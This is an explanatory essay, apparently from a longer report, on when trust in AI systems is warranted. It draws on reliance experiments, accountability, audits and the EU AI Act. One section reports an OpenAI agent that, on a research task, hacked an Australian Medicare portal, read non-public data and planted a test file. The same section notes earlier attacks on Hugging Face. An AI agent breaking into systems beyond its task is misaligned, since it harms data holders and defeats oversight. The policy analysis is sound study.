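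Two of the studies use a third approach, the dominance view, which assesses whether the technology improved or worsened people's decisions overall. In the example, the advice corrected 9 of the caseworker's mistakes and introduced 4 new ones, so its overall influence was good.

Simpler measures can hide all this. The caseworker's final answer agrees with the system's in 94 of the 100 files. That figure could describe someone who follows good advice or someone who hardly looks at the files. Raees and Papangelis found that eight studies reported such agreement rates and eight reported how often people switched their answers, but neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct.

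### Whether people and AI do better together

With the system's help, the caseworker gets 90 files right: 78 that both judged correctly, 9 on which she switched to the system's answer, and 3 on which she kept her own. That is better than the 85 she got right alone, but no better than the system would have done without her. A manager who compared only her two scores would conclude that the partnership works. A manager who compared her new score with the better of the two working alone would see no gain in accuracy from involving her, only whatever else a human reviewer provides, such as a reason the claimant can challenge.

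To beat the system, she has to give the right final answer in more than 12 of the 19 disagreements. For example, if she switched to the system's answer in 9 of the 12 files where it was right and kept her own in 5 of the 7 where it was wrong, the pair would get 92 files right. People using AI therefore do better than either would alone only if they can tell good advice from bad to some extent. They also need to make different mistakes from the system. If the caseworker had been wrong about every file the system got wrong, she could not have raised the score above 90.

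The experiments suggest that appropriate reliance on AI is hard to produce. Raees and Papangelis report that people often rely on AI too much or too little and so make worse decisions. Among the studies they reviewed, seven found that an intervention or task feature improved appropriate reliance, five found that it reduced appropriate reliance, and six found no clear effect.

Explanations, the most obvious remedy, have had disappointing results. The review lists two common kinds as having no effect on appropriate reliance: those that show which features of a case influenced the output, and those that show similar past examples. Several studies have found that explanations lead people to over-rely on AI. An explanation may also be wrong when the output is right, or sound convincing when the output is wrong, so the user has to check both.

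Showing the AI's uncertainty also had no effect in the one study of it that the review cites. This is surprising, because a well-founded warning of uncertainty ought to help people choose which outputs to override, but one study can't show that such warnings never work. Users may need to learn from experience how often outputs with a stated confidence of 70% are correct. In the chatbot experiments mentioned earlier, people favoured accurate assistants over inaccurate ones only when they received feedback.

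The more successful interventions made people think. One, "cognitive forcing", slows users down before they can accept advice, for instance by making them commit to an answer first. Seeing a second opinion also helped. People over-relied less when a correct answer was worth the effort of checking. For example, Raees and Papangelis write that someone will examine AI advice more carefully to avoid sending an unprofessional email to her boss than to decide whether a tweet sounds cheerful.

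This suggests that over-reliance depends partly on incentives. A caseworker has to use her own time to check carefully, but it is the claimant who suffers if she doesn't. If her managers count only closed files, an extra explanation on her screen only gives her more to read.

Some language models now display a "chain of thought", a step-by-step account of reasoning that appears before the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that these accounts, which look as if they would help users catch mistakes, encourage people to see the model as humanlike and as a superior source of knowledge, and so to defer to it. This fits Goldman's warning about smooth arguments and the earlier finding that people trust fluent answers whether or not they are true. To measure the effect, researchers would need to show people the same right and wrong answers with and without the visible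 reasoning, and count how often they accepted each.

All these findings may not apply to the benefits office. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices, and seven simulated the AI. The average study had about 309 participants, but 45% of the studies gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise. An experienced caseworker might notice mistakes that a novice would miss, but caseworkers also have heavy workloads and deadlines that participants in experiments usually don't, which could leave them less time to check.

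### Turning to AI out of distrust

People may also defer to AI because they distrust other people. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) calls this "deferred trust", in which someone who considers human advisers biased or unreliable relies instead on an AI system that seems more neutral or competent.

They tested the idea on 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university, 45 of them women, with an average age of about 19. The students rated how much they trusted various advisers and then read 30 short scenarios. Some scenarios were factual, such as finding out when the light bulb was invented, and others were emotional or moral, such as what to do if you want revenge. For each scenario, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult, or a priest as their guide.

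The students chose adults 35.05% of the time, AI 28.29%, and peers 25.29%, but their choices varied greatly with the question. In a group of nine mostly factual scenarios, they chose AI 73.8% of the time, while they usually preferred people for social and moral questions. This pattern alone doesn't show that they distrust people, since a student who trusts her mother completely might still ask a chatbot about a light bulb.

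The evidence for deferred trust comes from statistical models of three scenarios in which students preferred AI. Students who had given lower trust ratings to priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI. But the models predicted individual choices poorly. Their AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, were 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63, and varied so much between test runs that guessing might have done as well. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas emphasise average precision instead, on which the models scored between 0.86 and 0.88. That measure tends to be high whenever most people make the choice being predicted, as they did here.

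The study's design may also have produced some of the pattern. Each student had to pick one of five guides, so those who trusted adults, peers and priests less had little left to choose except AI or a voice assistant. Choosing AI doesn't show that distrust made them trust it more. The researchers also measured existing distrust without trying to change it, so they could not show that it caused the choices. A better test would give people evidence that a human adviser was unreliable and then see whether they accepted more of an AI's answers, both right and wrong.

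Deferred trust, if it exists, may or may not be reasonable. Raz's test depends on which adviser would help a person more, so learning that a human adviser is incompetent is a good reason to look elsewhere, but it is not evidence that the AI is any good. A claimant whose last caseworker was prejudiced against him might welcome an automated decision, but the system's developers may have trained it on that caseworker's old files.

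### What people say and what they do

*What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of more than 450 people from over 30 countries. It covered 16 imaginary AI products, including a driverless bus, a tool to help jurors, and an app that checks photographs for skin diseases. Participants saw the products in pairs and chose which they would be more likely to trust as users and which they thought would give better output. Inie analysed almost 3,000 written comments explaining these choices.

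People can judge a product's accuracy and its privacy differently. One South African participant disliked a product's collection of her data but expected the data to make it more accurate, so reading only her accuracy rating or only her privacy complaint would give a misleading picture of her trust in it. The researcher's description of a product also affected some participants' answers. The survey is useful evidence of what people consider when thinking about trust, but it cannot show whether they would use these products, because none of them could have done so.

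People's stated trust in AI does not always match their behaviour. Everett and colleagues describe many cases in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it, perhaps because they were anxious about new technology or thought the risk was too high. They also report a study across several cultures in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

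That result has more than one explanation. Participants may have relied on AI more than they liked to admit, or they may have found a particular argument convincing, whoever made it, and changed their minds without deferring to anyone. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by presenting the advice without an argument, so that the only reason to accept it would be its source.

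Some researchers have tried to measure trust in AI with the "trust game", in which one player gives money to another, here an AI, who decides how much to return. As Everett and colleagues note, an AI system is unlikely to value money as people do, so a player who hands over a large sum may trust the system or may simply be guessing that it has no use for the money.

High use is no better as evidence of trust if people have no choice. The benefits office could report that all 100,000 claimants "used" its system last year, but the number would be the same if they all thought the system was unfair.

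## Does warranted trust need accountability as well as reliability?

A claimant who cannot avoid a benefits office's AI system might still have good grounds to trust it. To explain why, the office's director could quote the system's error rate or name the official who will answer for its mistakes. It is disputed whether warranted trust requires both reliability and accountability.

### The case for reliability alone

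People rely on many instruments without knowing who would be accountable for a failure. A nurse rarely knows who made her thermometer, and she does not seem to need to know if it has been right for years. On one view, accountability matters only after something goes wrong, so it matters less when a system fails less often, and people ask who is to blame mainly when they can't find out how reliable a system is.

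Durán and Pozzi make a point that seems to support this. It is reasonable to demand an explanation or an apology from a friend who reveals a secret, but silly to demand either from a lamp that doesn't light. If a fraud-detection system is an instrument like a lamp, demanding accountability from it looks equally confused. But people can demand accountability from those who make the system, just as someone whose lamp catches fire can reasonably expect an explanation from the manufacturer.

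The thermometer example also proves less than it seems to, because accountability may be why the nurse's thermometer works. The manufacturer would lose sales if its thermometers were bad, the hospital checks them, and a regulator can order a recall, though the nurse doesn't have to think about any of this.

### A motive to keep the system reliable

Test results show how a system has performed so far. Whether it performs as well next year depends on people continuing to pay for tests, retraining and investigations, and accountability can give them a reason to do so.

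Suppose the benefits office's vendor can spend an amount c on testing an update. Skipping the tests raises the chance of serious harm by d. If harm occurs, there is a chance q that someone will detect it and trace it to the vendor, which then pays a penalty s. A vendor that cares only about money will take care if

d × q × s > c.

Suppose the tests cost £1 million, skipping them adds 0.1 to the chance of harm, and the penalty is £50 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, the tests save the vendor an average of £0.5 million in penalties (0.1 × 0.1 × £50 million). That is less than they cost, so the vendor skips them. At a 30% chance of detection they save £1.5 million, so the vendor pays for them. The tests save more than they cost only if the chance of detection is above 20%.

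The government could instead raise the penalty. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed £100 million. But a vendor with only £60 million to lose couldn't lose more than that, however large the penalty, so the tests would save it only £0.6 million on average. Better detection, for instance through reinvestigating a random sample of claims, would give this vendor a reason to run the tests, though the office would have to pay for it.

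Real vendors have motives besides avoiding penalties. Their engineers may take pride in their work, and the company may not want to lose customers. These motives could be enough on their own, but a claimant can't see them, and because he is not the customer, he can't take his business elsewhere.

This argument concerns trust, but it values accountability only as a means to reliability. If something else kept the system reliable, accountability would add nothing. Accountability alone also doesn't make anyone's trust warranted. A caseworker who trusts the system because the vendor faces penalties will keep trusting it after it gets worse, unless she hears about the failures.

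### Repair when the system fails

Even a very reliable fraud system makes mistakes. If it cleared 99.9% of the 99,000 honest claims in the earlier example, it would still flag 99 of them. Those 99 people need the office to correct its mistakes, however low the overall error rate is.

Repair concerns trust in the office rather than in the software. In Baier's terms, the claimant trusts the office with his rent and counts on it to put things right if it stops the money by mistake. Figures on how quickly the office repays people are therefore evidence about whether his trust is warranted, but they don't help a caseworker decide whether to believe one of the software's flags.

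Appeals repair only the mistakes that people challenge. Suppose the office stopped payment on all 4,950 honest claims in the version of the example where the system wrongly flagged that many, and a fifth of the claimants appealed and won. The office would repay 990 people and leave 3,960 without their money, but it could truthfully say it had corrected every mistake brought to its attention. Some harms also can't be undone, since a back payment doesn't return a family to a home that the landlord has let to someone else.

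A defender of reliability could fairly object that repair doesn't require anyone to take the blame. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme pays injured people regardless of who was at fault, and a similar fund could pay wrongly flagged claimants. But someone would still have to run the fund, decide who qualifies, and answer for those decisions.

### Reasons and a way to object

Suppose the system were never wrong, and the office stopped a fraudster's rent money without telling him why. There would be no mistake to correct, but many people would still think the office had treated him badly, because it used its power over him without giving him reasons or a chance to answer them.

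This complaint is about legitimacy, or whether the office has the right to make such a decision about him in this way. Accuracy does not establish that right, just as a neighbour's financial expertise does not entitle her to give anyone orders. Few people would accept a conviction without a trial because the police are usually right. A trial lets the defendant check that the court is applying a law that binds him, and it treats him as someone who can answer for himself.

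Trust and legitimacy do not always go together. Someone living under an efficient dictator may have excellent grounds to trust that their pension will arrive on time, though the dictator has no right to rule. A lawful new benefits office with fair hearings may still make too many mistakes for anyone to trust its first decisions.

Durán and Pozzi mention NarxCare, a system that could make objections harder. Doctors in the United States use it to score patients' risk of misusing pain medication, and the score can affect whether a doctor believes a patient. A patient who wants to dispute a high score may have little evidence except her own word, which the score has already made less credible. A right to object is worth little if the person hearing the objection starts by assuming that the score is correct.

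Hearings expose mistakes, so the argument for them is partly about incentives again. Some will say that this is the only value of reasons and hearings, and that hearings would be an expensive formality if a system were always right and everyone knew it. But that doesn't account for the fraudster's complaint, which was not that the office had got the facts wrong.

### Four combinations

Reliability and accountability can occur separately, and the benefits office could have either, both or neither.

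| | Accountable | Not accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Few wrong flags, clear reasons and working appeals | Few wrong flags, but no reasons or appeals |
| Unreliable | Many wrong flags, but quick reasons and repayment | Many wrong flags and nobody to complain to |

If the system is both reliable and accountable, the caseworker has grounds to rely on its flags and the claimant has grounds to trust the office, but not every use of such a system is acceptable. Even if the predictor of criminality based on ID photos were accurate, and a justice ministry answered for it, fined its makers for errors and compensated anyone wronged, a judge still could not use its score to justify a sentence. A sentence punishes a person for something he did. The curve of his mouth is not something he did, and he could hardly dispute it as he could dispute being at the scene of a crime.

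Whether a reliable system warrants trust when nobody is accountable for it depends on how it is used. A weather app whose maker has gone out of business may still warrant trust as long as its forecasts are accurate, because users can check it every day and delete it if it gets worse. A claimant can't do this with the fraud system. If the office stopped giving reasons and hearing appeals, the 99 people wrongly flagged would have no remedy, and people outside the office might not notice if that number rose to 500.

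If the system is unreliable but accountable, the claimant can trust the office to return money it wrongly takes from him, but not to avoid taking it in the first place. The caseworker has no good reason to believe the system's flags, but the office can at least learn from complaints where it is going wrong.

An unreliable system that nobody answers for deserves no trust from anyone, and a claimant it treats correctly has been lucky.

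Reliability seems to be enough for warranted trust when people can judge the results and stop using the system. A public office that holds power over people also needs accountability, partly because claimants need grounds to trust that it will correct mistakes, and partly because the office has no right to stop their payments unless it is accountable.

### Responsibility gaps

Accountability requires someone who can answer for what a system does. *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, is the best-known source of the argument that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be blamed for what it does. The machine keeps changing its behaviour after its makers release it, so neither they nor its users can predict what it will do. The machine isn't responsible either. Matthias concludes that societies must give up such machines or accept that nobody is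 responsible for some of what the machines do.

AI agents make the premise about control more plausible. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the United States Senate that agents often act too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, and that companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

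But people decide whether to release a system they cannot control afterwards. A tiger's owner knows it may bite, even if he cannot predict when. Similarly, a vendor can foresee that its fraud system will wrongly flag some honest people without knowing which ones.

Blame is also only part of accountability. A company can owe an explanation and compensation even if it did nothing wrong. Making it pay for all the harm its system causes does not weaken its motive to take care, because the tests still reduce its expected payments by d × q × s. If everyone was careful and nobody could have imagined that kind of failure, there may be nobody to blame. That seems tolerable as long as someone has to explain what happened and compensate the victims.

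Courts have generally rejected the excuse that a machine did it. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, cites a case in which Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal held the airline to what the chatbot had told a customer. Criminal law is different because laws against hacking generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is difficult to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

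Contracts can also create a gap. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If the benefits office signed such terms, it would have to pay for faults that only the vendor could fix. The vendor's penalty in the incentive calculation would fall towards zero.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Even when several people could be blamed for a failure, the blame sometimes falls on the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator who had little control over a failure can similarly absorb the blame for it, which protects the technology and its makers.

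Bryson offered driverless cars as a model of accountability, but a 2018 crash illustrates Elish's worry. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company, which settled with the victim's family, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Police said she had been streaming a television show at the time, so she bore some of the blame, but Uber had designed the car and given one person the tedious job of watching it.

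The caseworker with forty files to close by Friday could be in the same position. If she confirms a wrong flag, the director can say that a human made the decision. The office would appear accountable, but it would sanction someone who could do little to prevent the next mistake.

The remedy is to hold people responsible in proportion to the control they had. An investigator should ask what each person could have done differently with the time and information they had. If the caseworker had five minutes for each file, most of the responsibility lies with the manager who set the target. If she had an hour and didn't open the file, she bears more of it. Even if she was careless, the vendor owes no less for a defective product.

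### Accountability that damages the work

In her Reith Lectures, O'Neill warned that accountability can harm the work it is meant to improve. British governments had given teachers, doctors and police officers more and more targets and forms. She complained that officials often chose performance indicators because they were easy to measure, not because they measured quality well. Professionals then had an incentive to improve the indicator at the expense of the work. They mostly had to answer to departments and regulators, although the stated aim was to serve the public. She feared that the resulting suspicion and low morale would make professionals cynical and so give the public real grounds for mistrust.

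Suppose the benefits office reprimands caseworkers for every fraud they miss but never for stopping an honest claim. A caseworker could then protect herself by stopping every claim that looked slightly odd. Durán and Pozzi cite Philip Nickel on a similar problem in medicine, where doctors prescribe unnecessary drugs, such as antibiotics for a cold, because they fear breaching their patients' trust.

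This is a problem for the argument from incentives, because if the office measures the wrong thing, a larger penalty only gives people a stronger motive to do the wrong thing.

O'Neill proposed keeping accountability in a different form, which she called "intelligent accountability". Independent people who understand the work judge its quality and leave professionals some room to run their own affairs. The benefits office, for example, might ask housing lawyers to review a random sample of claims, including some that the office paid, and to publish both kinds of mistake. These reviews would cost more than counting closed files, and the reviewers might grow too friendly with the staff, but caseworkers would have much less reason to stop honest claims.

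### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, using government emails and text messages.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in some reports), it hacked into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics. It read non-public statistics and parts of internal files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

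| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

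The government learned of the breach 83 days after it happened, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 of those days. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September, he said the company had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts".

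Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he conceded the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it, and OpenAI said it would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon promised closer monitoring of models in training and a review of agents' tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

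Kwon's admission about discovery matters most for the argument from incentives, because it implies that q, the chance that anyone else would have detected the breach, was low. A company that alone knows about a breach can compare the penalty for reporting it with the expected penalty for keeping quiet. With the benefits vendor's figures and a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty for keeping quiet is £5 million, so the vendor will report the breach only if reporting costs it less than that.

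Leniency towards companies that report harm can solve this problem, but it can also remove their motive to prevent harm. Suppose tests that cost £1 million lower the chance of harm by 0.1. If the vendor expects to pay less than £5 million for a reported harm, the tests save it less than £0.5 million on average, so it will report harm but won't pay for the tests. A much harsher penalty for concealment would give it a motive to do both. Suppose it would pay £11 million for a harm it reported and £120 million for one it hid. Hiding a harm would cost it £12 million on average, so it would report. The tests would save it £1.1 million on average, so it would pay for them too. This works only if the vendor is rich enough for the larger penalty to be a real threat.

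All this assumes that the company looks for breaches. OpenAI found this one during a review it began after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. Information Age reports that the review was costing more than US$500,000 a day. O'Neill's warning applies here, because if regulators ranked companies by the number of incidents they reported, the company that searched hardest would look worst.

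OpenAI appears to have avoided any legal sanction. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a November report from the news aggregator HeadTopics, states that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was unlikely to face consequences. It also states that federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The police's reason for not investigating would not show that the hack was legal.

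The repair was modest, though the known damage was also modest. OpenAI apologised and gave the government technical information. The minister responsible for the portal asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. The recommendations include options for a new offence, which Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* describes as covering companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their AI models from causing harm. The recommendation on incident reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, although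 several outlets reported that companies would have to disclose incidents. The government did not publish the review's findings.

Internal government messages became public on 23 November because a senator had asked for them. They show that the head of information security at Services Australia had planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". An aide to the minister suggested telling Australia's AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The prospect of questions seems to have prompted officials to act, though the aide may have cared as much about the record as about the institute's help.

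### The Hawley and Murphy bill

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill addresses the difficulty of proving that a company intended its agent to hack. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage.

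According to Dickinson Wright's article of 9 November, the bill is not yet law. If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and many of them want to regulate AI. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

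Senator Hawley overstated the effect of this liability when he said it would give AI companies "every incentive" to keep their products safe. The bill would raise the penalty, but MeriTalk's summary mentions no duty to report breaches, and a large penalty has little effect if nobody finds out about the breach. Liability for what a company knew could also give it an incentive not to test whether its agents can hack. The words "had reason to know" weaken that incentive, since a developer could not escape liability just by choosing not to look. A prosecutor would still have to learn about the hack and trace it to the developer's agent.

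## Can regulators, auditors and certificates give the public good reason to trust?

A claimant whose rent money has stopped cannot test the benefits office's fraud-detection system himself. Any good reason he has to trust its results must come from someone who can check the system and act if it is bad.

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that members of the public are mostly "subject to AI". People often don't know that a system has been used on them, and they meet too many systems to assess each one. Researchers who study trust in AI usually imagine instead a user who chooses a system, watches how it performs, and decides whether to keep relying on it.

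Knowles and Richards consider a model from research on organisations in which a person forms a belief about someone's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk of trusting them, and then acts. The claimant has trouble at every stage. He lacks the expertise to judge the system, and nobody has described the risks to him. The office will also score his claim whatever he decides, so his distrust puts no pressure on the vendor.

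They conclude that the public can trust only "AI-as-an-institution", by which they mean the rules that organisations must follow when they build and use AI, and the people and resources that enforce those rules. Trusting this institution is different from trusting the organisations themselves. A claimant might think the vendor is greedy and the office is incompetent, but still trust that an inspector would stop them from using a bad system.

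### Signs, norms and powers

The sociologist Anthony Giddens distinguished three structures that make up an institution, and Knowles and Richards apply them to AI. Signification consists of signs that get their meaning from the institution, such as a doctor's white coat. Legitimation consists of norms and values, which become visible when the institution punishes a member for breaking them. Domination is power over things, such as money and equipment, or over other people.

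For the fraud system, signification might be a certificate on the office's website. Legitimation might be a published rule that at least 90% of flags must be sound before the office can stop payments based on them. Domination might be a regulator's power to switch the system off. The certificate means little if nobody knows what rule a system has to meet to get one, and the rule will not protect anyone if the regulator cannot enforce it. Knowles and Richards add that people have more reason to trust power when the institution itself limits it, so the regulator should also have to answer to a court.

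People usually see these structures only through representatives, such as a caseworker, an inspector, or a minister on television. Knowles and Richards use the term "facework" for what these representatives do to show that the institution is working properly. Good facework includes announcing that a regulator has found and withdrawn a harmful system, while bad facework includes hiding failures, making grand promises about future AI, and letting every organisation certify itself.

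Knowles and Richards also count explaining a system's inner workings to the public as bad facework, because it implies that ordinary people have to judge the system for themselves. Their objection seems right for explanations of a neural network's weights, but not for explanations of the reasons for a decision. They do want the public to be able to challenge AI systems, and they expect lawsuits to help settle which systems count as trustworthy.

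Many developers already record what data they used, how they tested a system and what it is for, but mostly for colleagues and customers. Knowles and Richards want documents that outside auditors can check, and doubt that the public could read them like nutrition labels. They also propose something like case law, a collection of decisions about particular systems that auditors could cite, so that different auditors would judge similar systems similarly.

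The paper argues from theory and reports no data on whether such an arrangement would increase trust. Its claim that "seeking to earn trust forces one to become more trustworthy" is also too optimistic. A regulator could seek trust by publicising two successful prosecutions and keeping quiet about the complaints it ignored. The fraudulent psychiatrist Zholia Alemi worked in a profession with plenty of rules and signs of authority. Such signs give people good reason to trust only if they are harder to get for those who don't deserve them.

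### When an assurance is evidence

Suppose the claimant thinks the fraud system is equally likely to be good or bad, where "good" means that it keeps one stated contract, such as the 90% rule. He then learns that it has a label given to 95% of good systems and 90% of bad ones. Out of 100 good and 100 bad systems, 95 good ones and 90 bad ones would have the label. The chance that a labelled system is good is therefore 95/185, or about 51%, barely more than the 50% he started with.

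Suppose the system has passed an audit that 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones pass. Out of 100 good and 100 bad systems, 110 would pass and 90 of those would be good, so his confidence that the system is good should rise to about 82%.

More good systems get the label than pass the audit, yet the audit is far better evidence. What matters is how much more often good systems succeed than bad ones:

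odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad).

The last fraction is about 1.06 for the label and 4.5 for the audit. The starting odds matter too. If one system in five were good, passing the same audit would raise the claimant's confidence to only about 53%.

A missing label can be more informative than a label. If 5 good systems and 10 bad ones lack the label, an unlabelled system has a 33% chance of being good. A vendor may therefore need the label even when it is very weak evidence that its product is good.

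The audit loses much of its value if the vendor controls who carries it out or what the auditor can see.

| What the vendor can show | Good systems that get it | Bad systems that get it | Chance that a system with it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| The audit | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| One pass from up to three auditors, with any failures kept secret | 99.9% | 48.8% | 67% |
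| The audit, when half of bad systems have faults the auditor cannot see | 90% | 55% | 62% |

In the third row, each auditor is as good as before, and their mistakes are independent. But the vendor can keep trying auditors until one passes the system, so a bad system has nearly an even chance of passing. The vendor could get a similar result from one auditor who was lenient because she hoped for more work. In the last row, the auditor is honest and competent, but half of the bad systems have their faults in files she never received, so those systems pass as often as good ones.

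Bad systems also have to be likely to fail the audit. A high pass rate doesn't prove that the audit is too easy, since vendors may fix their systems before the audit. A regulator could check by giving auditors a system it had secretly degraded, much as a tester could degrade the fraud system to see whether caseworkers' trust was warranted.

A law can also give people reason to trust AI systems without informative certificates. If the threat of fines raised the share of good systems from 50% to 80%, a claimant would have more reason to trust a randomly chosen system than the label could give him.

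### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), its approach to trustworthiness is based on the 2019 European guidelines, which came with a voluntary checklist. The Act turns many of the guidelines' concerns, such as human oversight, robustness and data quality, into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, so the invented fraud system would probably qualify if the office were in the EU.

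Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. Under Article 43, the provider of a system used to assess benefit claims does this itself. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need their approval, such as many medical devices. After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles.

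The provider also has to keep technical documents that the authorities can demand, much as Knowles and Richards wanted, and if it breaches its duties it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Without the documents and the fines, the mark would resemble the label in the example, because a vendor with a bad system might sign in good faith or because it expected nobody to check. Whether they deter a careless vendor depends on how often the authorities check.

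None of these duties applied to benefits systems in December 2026. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that entered into force in July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law and from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, so claimants cannot rely on the fines before then.

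### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

*Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022), which discusses a draft of the EU's AI Act, observes that the EU treats trustworthiness as a matter of managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 9 of the final version requires providers to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risks are "judged to be acceptable". Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the EU has confused the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks, and that its simple idea of trust leads it to promise too much. People could then trust AI more or less than it deserves.

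Suppose the vendor of the benefits office's system decides that wrongly flagging 99 of 99,000 honest claims is an acceptable risk, given how much fraud the system catches. The claimants who bear this risk had no part in that decision. One of them could agree that this error rate is reasonable for the country as a whole and still distrust the office, because he knows it takes eight months to correct a mistake.

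*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that judgements about acceptable risk unavoidably depend on values, so people who can legitimately speak for fundamental rights and the public interest should take part in them. The European Commission's draft seemed stricter than the final wording because it required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. The article argues that this would not necessarily have made systems more trustworthy, and that a test of reasonableness could serve the Act's aims. Strictness might not be enough, because a vendor could do everything possible to improve a system that predicts crime from faces and the system could still be unfit for use.

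There is still a good case for the EU's approach. An inspector can check a risk assessment but not a vendor's goodwill, and a court cannot fine a company for failing to deserve trust in general. Every useful system carries some risk, so a law that permits any of them has to set a limit on how much is acceptable. Knowles and Richards also want institutions to explain what they mean by "trustworthy", and a legal threshold at least gives officials a definite standard to explain.

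The threshold is therefore defensible as law, but "compliant" would be a clearer word for a system that meets it. A claimant could then ask what the system complied with and who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Calling the system "trustworthy" can lead claimants to think that someone has already answered those questions for them.

### The White House accord

The United States has taken a lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers, in which each company monitors its models for dangers such as hacking, sets up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

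The companies choose and hire the auditors. An auditor can report problems to the board committee, which is supposed to get them fixed, but a company that ignored the report would face no legal penalty. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later.

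Avani Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI audits, points to a gap in the third layer. The accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could both keep the commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that audits safety controls it helped to design. She also warns that customers might mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system. Her company would profit from stricter standards, but her concern is justified, because a vendor that can choose its auditor and limit what the auditor sees can weaken the audit.

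A public register of auditors, as proposed in California's bill AB 1405, would deal with part of this problem by helping customers find out who carried out an audit and giving them somewhere to complain about a bad one. It would do less about the problem of payment, because a registered auditor who depends on one large client still has the same reason to be lenient.

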